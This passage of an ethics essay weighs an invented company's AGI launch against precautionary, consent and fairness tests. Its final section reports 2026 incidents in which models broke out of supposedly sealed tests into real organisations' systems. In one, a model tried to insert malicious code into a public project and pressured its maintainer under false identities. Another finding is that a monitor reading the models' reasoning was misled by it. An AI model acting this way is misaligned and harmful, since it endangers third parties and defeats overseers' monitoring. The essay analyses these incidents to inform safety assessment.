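The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to certain conditions, which he takes from John Rawls. In *Ethics and Global Climate Change* (2004), he applies it only when people lack reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain above the minimum that caution secures, and face unacceptable outcomes if they are not cautious. In 2006 he added that the outcomes must be realistic. He argues that climate change meets the first three conditions because nobody knows how likely abrupt changes are, stabilising emissions was widely thought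 to cost only about 2% of world output, and some of the possible effects are catastrophic.

AGI research meets the first condition fairly clearly. Jones's middle cutoff for growth alone falls inside the range of 0.5% to 10%, so the verdict depends on which figure an assessor uses. If every figure in the range led to the same verdict, the assessor could calculate with the range and would not need a special rule.

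It also meets the third condition, since extinction is unacceptable to almost everyone. But the rule only makes sense if the cautious option is acceptable, which some people deny. Besides counting daily deaths, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that other threats to humanity's survival would remain and would probably grow as new technologies appear.

There is more disagreement about whether the danger is realistic. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano opened his lectures by saying that there was a high risk of AI systems taking over within three years. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On artificial superintelligence and the problem of charismatic extinction threats*, accept that superintelligence is possible but warn that vivid stories, such as Skynet in the *Terminator* films, interfere with people's judgement of the risk. People can only worry about so much, so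 they may worry too little about a duller threat such as climate change. This is a reason to check where a fear comes from, but a frightening film does not make the danger any less real. The invented company plans to let its system help design its own successor, and a loss of control during that work is at least plausible.

The sharpest dispute is over how much there is to gain. On Jones's middle assumption, a comfortable person might care little about even unlimited wealth, but few people would dismiss a halved death rate. The condition therefore fails if only AGI could lengthen lives that much, but comes closer to holding if safer AI could do it just as soon. On the economist Jonathan Aldred's reading of the condition, some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them, so it could hold however large the gains from AGI were.

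Never launching guarantees the minimum but gives up the most potential benefit. A short delay gives up little, but it doesn't guarantee the minimum if the danger remains afterwards. The best compromise is to delay the launch and cancel it if the danger turns out to be permanent. If the company could discover this in time and would then cancel, delaying would score almost 40 in the last column of the first table, making its worst case nearly as good as that of never launching.

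Steel thinks that Gardiner's conditions make the choice too easy. When a precaution requires little sacrifice and is certain to prevent a catastrophe, most decision rules recommend it, so agreement about such cases is little help with harder ones. AGI is one of the harder cases, because so much may be lost whether or not precautions are taken. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes that Gardiner has found a common core, using examples from navigation to argue that precautionary practices are too varied to rank from weak to strong. Gardiner's conditions are still useful for deciding what to investigate. For AGI, that is mainly how much the system would achieve that safer research could not.

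### Precautions in proportion to the threat

Steel answers Sunstein with proportionality, the idea that precautions should be more forceful when a threat is more plausible and more severe. He makes this more exact by requiring consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means that if several precautions pass that test, the less costly ones are preferable.

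The rule "if an activity could possibly cause extinction, ban it" fails the consistency test, because a ban on AGI could possibly cause extinction too, for example by leaving people without a defence against some future plague. A rule that requires evidence does better: "if there is scientific evidence that a system could escape human control and cause extinction, keep it out of wide use until its developer can show otherwise". This rule would count against a six-month hold on the company's system only if there were similar evidence that the hold could cause extinction.

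The result depends on how the rule defines the harm. If it covered any large loss of life, deaths for want of new treatments would also count against the hold. Sunstein could fairly object that limiting the rule to extinction favours caution. The limit can be defended on the grounds that a delay leaves survivors who can make up for it and extinction does not, though that will not comfort people who are dying now. Their deaths count against the hold only if the system would have saved them, and the evidence for that should meet the same standard as the evidence of danger.

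Competition can also undermine consistency. If a careful company's withdrawal would let a reckless rival build AGI first, the same precautionary rule that supports withdrawal would also count against it. This gives the assessor another reason to look for a measure that covers both companies.

If a hold with clear conditions for lifting it and a permanent ban would both deal with the danger, the hold is more efficient. A warning label would be less burdensome than either, so the assessor first has to say how much a precaution must achieve. Steel adds that not knowing which measure is most efficient is no reason to keep putting off a decision.

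### Is general intelligence itself the danger?

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) suggests that general intelligence may harm the survival of any species that has it. He therefore doubts that better safety research could make AGI acceptable, which most arguments for caution assume. Horseshoe crabs have lasted about 450 million years, while humans have existed for about 300,000 and can already destroy themselves in several ways. Animals survived past mass extinctions because they were small, ate many kinds of food or could shelter, not because they were clever. Klotz also cites a 2016 study that found that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction, partly because they breed more slowly. He concludes that even an AGI with good aims could have the same problem, since it could change the world faster than it could predict the results.

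If he is right, the danger belongs in the last column of the table and no delay would remove it. But there is little evidence for this. Humans are the only example of general intelligence at this level, and they have not died out. The long-lived species he cites survived, but far more simple species went extinct. He also concedes that a more advanced intelligence might cope with an asteroid better than any species has so far, and that 300,000 years is too short a record to judge by.

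Klotz wants AGI's supporters to show that the risks are manageable, instead of leaving its opponents to show that they are not. He does not ask for a ban. He calls his version of the precautionary principle the "strongest formulation", but its wording is close to the Rio Declaration's, which does not mention the burden of proof. His argument for shifting that burden needs something like the Wingspread statement.

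### Evidence that comes too late

A more urgent argument for acting under uncertainty is that the uncertainty may not end in time. Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, makes this argument in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay published in *Time* in October. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He does not claim that this figure is precise, and says it reflects how many basic disputes about AI remain open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course, thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and wants AI development to pause now.

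Odds like his justify delay without a special rule for worst cases. If the system in the table has a 50% chance of being safe and a 25% chance of each kind of danger, delaying is worth 60 on average, proceeding 50 and never launching 40. His point about timing matters more when the estimated risk is lower. If critics must prove the danger first, and the proof will arrive only when it is too late to use, they lose even if they are right, which is a strong reason to put the burden of proof on developers. But the same argument could be used against almost any new technology, so it also needs independent evidence that the threat is plausible.

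A pause can be temporary and conditional. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, November 2026) defends a plan in which one company stops training more capable models and resumes if the others do not follow. This would sacrifice much less than stopping permanently, so it does better on Steel's test of efficiency.

### Is delay the greater danger?

Opponents of precaution say it puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. In 2004 the philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle, under which people are presumed free to innovate and those who want restrictions must justify them, counting the benefits lost as well as the harms prevented. The investor Marc Andreessen went further in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023, arguing that slowing AI down would cause deaths, which he compared to murder. Nordmann had objected in 2007 to a similar accusation, which treats a benefit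 that might never come as if someone were already withholding it.

More's demand to count lost benefits is reasonable, and Steel's consistency test already includes part of it. Andreessen's claim has the weakness Sunstein found in the strong precautionary principle, because if possible deaths are enough to rule out an option, they rule out launching as well as delaying.

The two mistakes may also differ in how easily people could correct them. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that regulating AI too little would be far worse than regulating it too much, and that a halt is unlikely to last an extremely long time. She compares people who fear a permanent halt to someone on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again. Her argument is persuasive for a pause of a few years, but less so for people who would die during the pause, and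 it depends on later governments being willing to lift the restrictions.

The most serious argument for haste is that AGI might prevent some other catastrophe. Suppose the first table had a fourth column for a disaster that kills everyone unless AGI arrives at once, so that proceeding scores 100 and the other options score 0. Every option would then have extinction as its worst case, so maximin would rank them equally. Delaying and never launching would each have a maximum regret of 100, against 80 for proceeding, so the best option under minimax regret would change from delaying to proceeding.

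Anyone could therefore reverse the verdict by adding a suitable disaster, because neither rule depends on how likely the disaster is. Gardiner's demand for realistic outcomes has to apply to this column as strictly as to the others. People who want to develop AGI quickly should have to name the disaster and explain why only AGI could prevent it, and only if it is developed now.

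## Testing for consent, fairness and a legitimate decision-maker

An assessor who weighs expected harms and benefits or applies a precautionary rule is comparing outcomes. But people can also object to how others made a decision for them. A surgeon who operates without asking wrongs the patient, even if the operation saves his life. The invented company wants to take a 0.5% to 10% risk of killing everyone and has asked nobody outside the company, so it could be wronging people even if the expected benefits were large.

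### A right not to be put at risk

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman would cause 0.9 deaths on average and releasing the gas would cause ten, so an expected-value calculation favours sending him. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to send him, because sending him would be unfair and might violate his rights. The calculation adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them, so enough benefit to a company's customers could outweigh any danger to its neighbours.

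One remedy is to give everyone a right not to be put in danger by others. Taken strictly, this right would forbid driving and even heating a house with coal, since the smoke endangers the neighbours.

An obvious fix is to ignore risks below some probability. The American philosopher Robert Nozick saw that this is hard to justify for people who believe in strict rights. They think that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so they set no minimum size for a harm that is certain, and they have no principled way to set a minimum probability. In practice, most proposed limits for lethal risks are one in 100,000 or one in a million, and Hansson had trouble finding any above one in 10,000. He stresses that the levels people accept may not be the ones they ought to accept. The invented company's lowest estimate is 50 times the highest of these limits.

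Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, looks for the answer in the nature of risk rather than rights. He distinguishes how probable a harm is from how normal it would be. A fatal crash on a careful drive is possible, but it would be abnormal and need a special explanation. This distinction might excuse ordinary driving, but it helps the company less, because nobody knows what would be normal for a system that designs its own successor.

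### Hansson's fair system of risks

Hansson keeps the right not to be exposed to risk and asks when other considerations can override it. If total benefits were enough to override it, one person could be sacrificed for another's gain. If each risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, driving would be forbidden again, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's trip. But the pedestrian may drive too, and she gains from a rule that lets everyone do so. People also exchange risks less directly. Someone may live beside a factory whose products she never uses, while a person far away lives beside the factory that makes the products she does use.

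This would still allow a two-class society in which the lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than with no society at all. To prevent such unfairness, Hansson adds that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to her advantage. He calls the rule preliminary, and it doesn't specify how to measure an advantage. But under it, the company must justify the risk to each person who bears it.

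The invented company would find this difficult. Driving works as a system because everyone can have the same permission and still be better off. If ten companies each had permission to run a 3% risk of extinction, and the risks were independent, the total risk would be about 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Sharing this permission makes everyone worse off, so the company would have to offer something else in return, such as a guaranteed share of the new treatments and income. Someone who would never receive either would bear the risk without benefiting, unless the system also protected her from some other danger.

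### Judging by prospects or by results

Contractualism seems well suited to this problem because it compares individual complaints instead of adding them up. But contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risk by each person's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) or by the outcomes people could end up with (*ex post*).

The philosopher Johann Frick defends judging by prospects. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes Frick's main example and then criticises it. In the example, a virus will kill a million children unless doctors give them one of three vaccines.

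| Vaccine | Effect | Each child's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All survive, but each has one paralysed leg | 0 | 0 |
| B | Each child separately has a 99.9% chance of full health | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| C | Works fully for all but 1,000 known children | 100% for those 1,000, 0 for the rest | 1,000 |

B is best if we judge by prospects. If full health scores 10, death scores 0 and life with a paralysed leg scores 8, B gives each child an expected score of 9.99, while A gives 8. Anyone who cared about only one of the children would choose B, whichever child it was. But A is best if we judge by results, because under B some child will almost certainly die, and death is grounds for a much stronger complaint than a paralysed leg. Scanlon originally judged by results, but later changed his position and credited Frick.

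Rüger thinks he should not have. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate boxes, one made of thin glass and 25 of thick glass. The villain will either shoot the hostage in the thin box, who will die, or shoot at the other 25, who will survive with injuries that lower their wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that a woman called Zeta is in the thin box, contractualists will spare her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of losing ten points if the villain shoots at the thin box (an average loss of 0.38), and a 25 in 26 chance of losing half a point if he shoots at the others (an average loss of 0.48). Judging by prospects then means letting him kill whoever is in the thin box, and Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should make that acceptable.

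*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma in which judging by results makes it hard to justify the risks of most public policy, while judging by prospects may be little different from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Neither approach gives much weight to a very unlikely catastrophe. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, describes a donor who can either cure ten patients who would otherwise die, or halve a one-in-a-million risk that an AI disaster kills all 100 million people in a country. The second option saves 50 lives on average. But the disaster will kill either everyone or no one, and almost certainly no one, whereas if each person's risk were independent, the donor could expect to save about 50 people. Each of the 100 million can therefore complain only of a death discounted by 99.99995%. Curran concludes that people who refuse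 to add up different people's complaints should cure the patients, whether they judge by prospects or by results.

Some philosophers do add up complaints, if each is serious enough to be compared with the greatest one. Curran's test is whether a person may refuse to bear the smaller burden when bearing it would spare someone else the greater one. Tiny risks fail this test, because a man who sees a child choking across the road must go and help despite the tiny chance that a car will kill him. The invented company's risk is larger. Few people would say that a man must accept a 10% chance of death to save a stranger, so complaints about the company's highest estimate pass, though the answer is less clear at 0.5%.

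### Where the two approaches part

The two approaches treat the invented programme's extinction risk similarly, but they disagree about scattered deaths. Suppose faults in the company's system would kill about 800 people around the world (an invented number), and each person's risk is one in ten million. A small benefit to everyone could justify that risk if we judge by each person's prospects, but not if we judge by results, because somebody will almost certainly die and small benefits to others do not answer her complaint.

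Now suppose the system would cause no scattered deaths but had a one-in-ten-million chance of killing everyone. The expected number of deaths is still 800, and each person's prospects are the same as before. But on Curran's version of judging by results, each complaint is only a ten-millionth as strong as before, so the risk is much easier to justify. This is the opposite of the common view that a risk of extinction is worse than the same expected number of scattered deaths. A contractualist who shares that view needs another reason for it, such as the loss of future generations.

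Contractualism can even favour the company. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a healthy 20-year-old has 60 years left and would gain nothing from the launch. A patient has five years left and would gain 20 more if the system led to a treatment in time. At a 10% risk of extinction, the 20-year-old loses six years on average. The patient gains more than that on average if the chance of a timely treatment is above about 36%. At a 0.5% risk, the chance of a timely treatment only has to be above about 1.6%.

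An assessor who looks only for the largest individual complaint would then approve the launch. Someone who thinks killing is worse than failing to save would give more weight to the 20-year-old's complaint. The comparison also assumes the patient could not wait for a safer system.

### Why everyone cannot have a veto

Doctors need each patient's informed consent, but Häggström explains that this rule does not extend easily to projects that affect everyone. If each person could refuse, a single objector could stop any such project, and most technological progress would end. Hansson thinks it is wrong to call an arrangement informed consent if people cannot refuse. Cancelling a project's launch would also affect people who had not agreed to the cancellation, including patients who might lose a treatment.

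One substitute is to ask what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson doubts this would settle much, because reasonable people follow different rules when they face risk, and nobody has shown that they would reach a consensus.

Another approach is to adopt the attitude to risk of the people affected, if it is known, and otherwise to be cautious on their behalf. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022) discusses an argument, made by others, that such caution might make it less important to prevent extinction, because humanity's survival carries serious risks for the people who will live later. An assessor therefore cannot assume that caution of this kind would count against the company.

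Under collective consent, a legitimate public body gives approval in place of each person. Van de Poel also includes such approval among his conditions for an experiment on society. Häggström argues for collective consent by returning to the taxi driver who wants to jump the opening bridge. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had asked few if any of the eight billion people who would share the risk of releasing the model GPT-5.

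Häggström accepts that Altman could not have given all of them a veto, but denies that this leaves companies free to go ahead. He expects their plans to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society even if nobody dies, and he thinks doing that without clear democratic consent would be an injustice to everyone. He calls for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, neither of which he saw when he wrote this in August 2025.

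Scientists have taken such a risk before without asking. When the first nuclear test took place in July 1945, it was still uncertain whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three physicists investigated and found this very unlikely, though they called further work "highly desirable" in their report. The test went ahead, and the atmosphere did not ignite. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Häggström points out that the people in charge did not know that then. Their success does not show that they were right to proceed. Hansson makes the same point about an engineer who allows a heavy load onto a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. Most people would say she acted wrongly even if the bridge held.

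American politics has since moved a little closer to what Häggström wanted. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that data centres became a prominent issue in major races before the midterm elections. But a candidate's position on data centres is weak evidence of whether voters accept a risk of extinction, and people vote on many other issues at the same time.

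### Who could consent for everyone?

The most familiar objection to democratic consent is that voters know too little. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) presents a survey of 2,000 American adults, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology. Just under half of respondents correctly judged whether AI can deceive people.

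Of the respondents who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can do, 79% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored lowest. But respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so people already alert to its dangers would have tended to score well. The result therefore does not prove that better information would make voters more cautious.

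*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites the philosopher David Estlund's argument that even if experts know more than other people, their knowledge does not by itself give them authority over others. For example, a doctor may know what a patient should eat without having the right to choose her meals.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) considers the claim that only democratic control can stop developers from illegitimately coercing people through the values they build into AI. Its supporters must show that such coercion is possible, that it would be unjustified, that a democratic process would justify it, and that rule by experts could not prevent it.

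In the invented case, the last step is the hardest, because a panel of independent scientists could also refuse the launch. The argument for a democratic decision is stronger if scientists estimate the chance of extinction, which they are better placed to do, and the public decides how much danger a longer life is worth, since scientific training doesn't prepare anyone to make that judgment.

If Americans approved the launch in a national vote, they would mostly be accepting a risk on behalf of other people, because they are about 4% of the world's population. A vote to refuse is easier to defend, because a country that stops its own research does not expose foreigners to a risk of extinction, though it may deprive them of treatments. Requiring every government to agree would give each one a veto. Approval by governments that together represent most of humanity would be a reasonable compromise,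 but no existing body has the power to grant it.

Future people cannot vote, and many will exist only if humanity survives. A trustee could represent them. Rost describes a theory in which a government's authority comes from its duty to act in people's interests. Under this theory, people need not have chosen their government, but they must be able to remove it. The unborn cannot remove a trustee, so a court or legislature would have to supervise theirs.

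A vote is also not enough to make a decision fair, because majorities can wrong minorities. Healthy voters might choose a long delay during which some patients would die, or they might approve a launch that others dread. A delay would be easier to justify to the patients if the government also paid for safer medical research and gave them wider access to experimental treatments.

Consent also has to be revocable. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines people as free when nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their lives, so even a kind master makes them unfree. Rost observes that voters can hand decisions to central banks and courts because they can monitor those institutions and take the power back. He argues that they might not be able to do this with a superintelligence whose reasoning nobody could follow. If so, the public has to give or refuse its consent before such a system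 exists, which for the invented company means by the end of month 18.

### Who gains and who loses?

A fair vote can still produce an unfair result, and the most obvious concern is jobs. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. These are expectations and may prove wrong, but they show how many people think they or others are likely to lose out.

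A government can replace lost wages more easily than lost influence. Workers can bargain partly because employers need them, and they would lose much of that power if AI could do their jobs, even if they received a generous income. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 63% of respondents thought a massive concentration of wealth and power was a good reason not to develop AI that matches human experts.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that compensation is often part of the argument for allowing useful but dangerous activities. The invented company could set up a fund for workers who lose their jobs, but it could not compensate anyone for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive the money.

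Some philosophers give extra weight to benefits for whoever is worst off. That can favour launching AGI sooner. Bostrom finds that the extra weight usually brings the launch date forward, and Jones finds that poor people would accept more risk in return for growth. But the result depends on who counts as worst off.

In an invented example, a safe system would add 20 years to everyone's life, and a ten-year delay would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 3%. Without the system, an 80-year-old would live eight more years and a 20-year-old 60 more.

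| | Launch now | Launch in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 80-year-old | 25.2 more years on average | 8 more years |
| 20-year-old | 72 more years on average | 77.9 more years on average |

If the worst off are the people with the least time left, the 80-year-old has priority and the company should launch now. If they are instead the people whose whole lives would be shortest, it may be better for the company to wait, because an early catastrophe would kill the 20-year-old at 20, while the 80-year-old has already lived four times as long. A child with a fatal disease would be among the worst off in both senses, so she has a stronger claim to an early launch than either.

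Poor people may have the most to gain from growth and new medicines, but they are often the last to benefit. If the company's treatments reached only rich countries, people in other countries would face the same risk of extinction for much less benefit. An assessor who gives priority to the worst off should therefore count only the benefits that someone has made a binding promise to deliver to them.

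### What the public wants

A poll can show whether a company's plans conflict with what people want, but its results don't amount to consent. They also depend heavily on the wording. In the Bryson Gillette survey from autumn 2025, a widely reported 64% of American adults opposed developing superhuman AI under present conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) shows that this figure combines people who want to wait until superhuman AI is proven safe and controllable with people who want it never to be developed, who made up 30% of the sample. Only 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible.

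The survey also asked about "expert-level" AI, which is closer to what the invented company plans to build. On this question, 17% said it should never be developed, and 40% said developers should wait for proof that it is safe and controllable.

Before answering, respondents read descriptions of both technologies. One included the claim that many AI researchers believe superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which may have alarmed some respondents. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, and even more supported heavily regulated development, the most popular approach in that group. Some of them must therefore have supported both policies, which are hard to reconcile.

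Forced choices avoid that problem. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reported the answers of 1,007 likely American voters, recruited from opt-in online panels. They considered a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, which would last until research proved such systems safe.

| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
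| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| Mandatory safety standards or temporary ban | 66% to 21% |

Support for the ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards rather than no regulation. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Many of these voters therefore seem to want proof of control without a general ban, which is close to a conditional hold on the invented company's system.

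Other surveys also found more worry than outright rejection. In an autumn 2026 AP-NORC poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation. In October 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults about AI more generally and found mixed opinions, with people seeing both risks and benefits. All these polls are American, so they leave out most of the people who would share the risk.

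In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable. The statement's website listed 71,390 signatures at one point, and Rost reports more than 133,000.

The list shows that people who agree on little else share this concern. Fortune (2025) names Steve Bannon, an ally of Donald Trump, and Mike Mullen, who was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. But the signatories chose themselves, and nobody counted the people who read the statement and declined to sign. Even 133,000 signatories are only about one person in 60,000 worldwide. The signatures also don't show how much public support the signatories would consider "strong", or whether they would object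 to the invented company's system, which might fall short of superintelligence.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much survey results depend on who takes part. In 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Of 89 people who attended a public event on the subject at Harvard, 93% already agreed before it began. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73% before the event to 85% afterwards, but these people had chosen to attend, so the change is little evidence of how the general public would respond.

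A citizens' assembly could provide better evidence, because its organisers select ordinary people at random and give them time to question experts who disagree. Not every event called an assembly works this way. The Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute held in Washington in 2026, was a one-day meeting of leaders and advocates.

For the invented company, an assembly with members from many countries could meet during training and report before the end of month 18. It should hear both the 0.5% and the 10% estimates, and the evidence on how soon patients might benefit. Its members should also weigh a launch against a conditional hold and safer medical research, because a choice only between a launch and a ban would leave out options many of them might prefer.

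## Checking the conditions for an experiment on society

A citizens' assembly willing to approve the invented programme would still have to set the terms. Such terms already exist for new drugs. *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016), an online guide to van de Poel's framework, points out that a company with a revolutionary cancer drug would face about a decade of trials before it could sell the drug. Apple faced nothing similar when it launched the iPhone in 2007, although smartphones later changed daily life for much of the world.

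Van de Poel proposes treating the introduction of any experimental technology as an experiment on society and asking whether it is acceptable. He thinks it is an experiment whether or not anyone calls it one, because some effects will appear only once people use the technology. Developers can at least run the experiment deliberately, taking precautions and keeping records.

### From medical codes to sixteen conditions

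In the 1980s, the engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as social experimentation and wanted to govern it by informed consent. That would give everyone a veto, and van de Poel objects that nobody can inform people about effects that are still unknown. He starts instead from four broader principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out for medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and be just.

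To find out what these principles require in practice, he examined three codes for research on people: the Nuremberg Code, which followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners; the 2013 version of the Helsinki Declaration; and the main article of the Common Rule, which governs such research in the United States. He labelled each article with the principle or principles that would justify it. For example, the duty to end a dangerous experiment comes under avoiding harm, and the duty to choose subjects fairly comes under justice.

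The four labels covered almost every obligation. In two cases he needed a fifth, responsibility, because the article also specified who had to act. He found nothing about justice in the Nuremberg Code, probably because it was a response to atrocities and nobody has revised it since. He infers that even the basic principles of research ethics can change.

Van de Poel then grouped similar obligations and asked whether each made sense outside a clinic. He kept monitoring almost unchanged and replaced individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body. He dropped the requirement, found in all three codes, that the benefits outweigh the risks, because people rarely know enough about an experimental technology to compare them. Instead, he required only that it be reasonable to expect some social benefit. This is a weak test for AGI because a project could pass it with a 0.5% or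 a 50% risk of extinction. An assessor must still judge separately how much risk the benefits justify.

Three of the 16 conditions come from incrementalism, the method of small steps and corrections. Popper wanted reformers to experiment on only a limited part of society, to contain the damage from errors. Lindblom argued that planners can't work out a comprehensive plan because they have too little information and too little capacity to process it, so they have to "muddle through". Collingridge added that a technology should stay flexible enough to change. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky warned that trying to prevent every expected danger can leave people less able to cope with unexpected ones, which is why van de Poel includes a condition on resilience.

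### The invented programme against the list

Suppose the invented company plans to test its finished system in a sealed environment for the last two months of training, then start using it for all of the company's research at once in month 19. Staff would check a sample of the system's logs every week, and the company would publish a safety summary in month 25, when sales begin. An assessor at the end of month 18 might judge the plan as follows.

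| | Condition | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Other reasonable ways of learning come first | Partly met | Two months of sealed tests, but no trial on a small project |
| 2 | Monitoring, with respect for privacy | Partly met | Staff see only a sample, up to a week late |
| 3 | Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Partly met | Staff can switch the system off, but have no rule for when |
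| 4 | Containment of risks as far as reasonable | Partly met | Sealed tests, followed by wide access to the company's network |
| 5 | Gradual scaling | Unmet | All research at once |
| 6 | Flexibility and no lock-in | Unmet | No plan for working without the system |
| 7 | No damage to resilience | Partly met | Researchers keep their jobs but lose practice |
| 8 | Reasonable expectation of social benefit | Met | Existing systems already speed up some research |
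| 9 | Clear responsibilities | Partly met | Managers are in charge, but no outsider can order a stop |
| 10 | Informed subjects | Unmet | First public summary in month 25 |
| 11 | Approval by democratically legitimate bodies | Unmet | The company has asked none |
| 12 | Influence for subjects | Unmet | Outsiders have no say in tests or stopping rules |
| 13 | Freedom to withdraw | Unmet | Nobody can opt out of a risk of extinction |
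| 14 | Protection of vulnerable people | Unmet | The company has not identified them |
| 15 | Fair distribution of hazards and benefits | Unmet | Owners take the profits and everyone shares the danger |
| 16 | Reversibility or, failing that, compensation | Unmet | No fund, and no possible remedy for extinction |

The plan meets one condition, partly meets six and fails nine. Van de Poel presents the list as a framework for argument rather than a checklist, so these totals are not a score. Each condition is a *prima facie* obligation, which people must fulfil unless they have a stronger moral reason not to, and experience may show that some conditions need revising. *New Technologies as Social Experiments* raises the question of whether any condition is essential to every legitimate experiment, and describes it as likely to remain very hard to answer. For a programme that might kill everyone,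 the strongest candidates are containment and the ability to stop, because if both fail, there may be nobody left to benefit from the other fourteen.

### When tests reached real systems

Developers test a model in a sealed environment to learn about it before it can hurt anyone outside. In 2026, several of these environments were less sealed than the testers thought.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were supposed to carry out a simulated break-in and had been told they had no internet access,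 but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its models internet access so they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen of these actions involved Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

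Monitoring was weak at both AISI and Anthropic. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and the alert came from general network security instead of a monitor designed for the test. Anthropic's first three incidents went back to April, and the two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that "you just don't test without monitoring", and that this failure was common to the various companies' incidents, though their causes differed.

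Anthropic's figures also show why checking a sample of transcripts is not enough. Someone who read 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts, chosen at random, would have had about a 96% chance of missing all six bad runs. The invented company should have software check every run as it happens and block dangerous actions before they take effect.

A monitor's reliability also depends on what it looks at. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), because the models had repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that it should not have made such strong claims about their beliefs based on what they wrote. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which read the models' reasoning after the event,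 would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning was persuasive enough to mislead the monitor too. Anthropic's live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but they were tested on incidents the company already knew about.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed AISI's worst case in a simulation. They added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample, although it usually said, when asked separately, that this would harm a real person. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in one run but said, when questioned about the same situation in another, that this would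 harm real people. An assessor should therefore give little weight to a model's answers about what it would do, and much more to what it does during long, difficult tasks.

Even good tests may not be enough to satisfy the first condition. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, partly because it had never tested its models on a task that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. It has since added such a test but expects other gaps remain.

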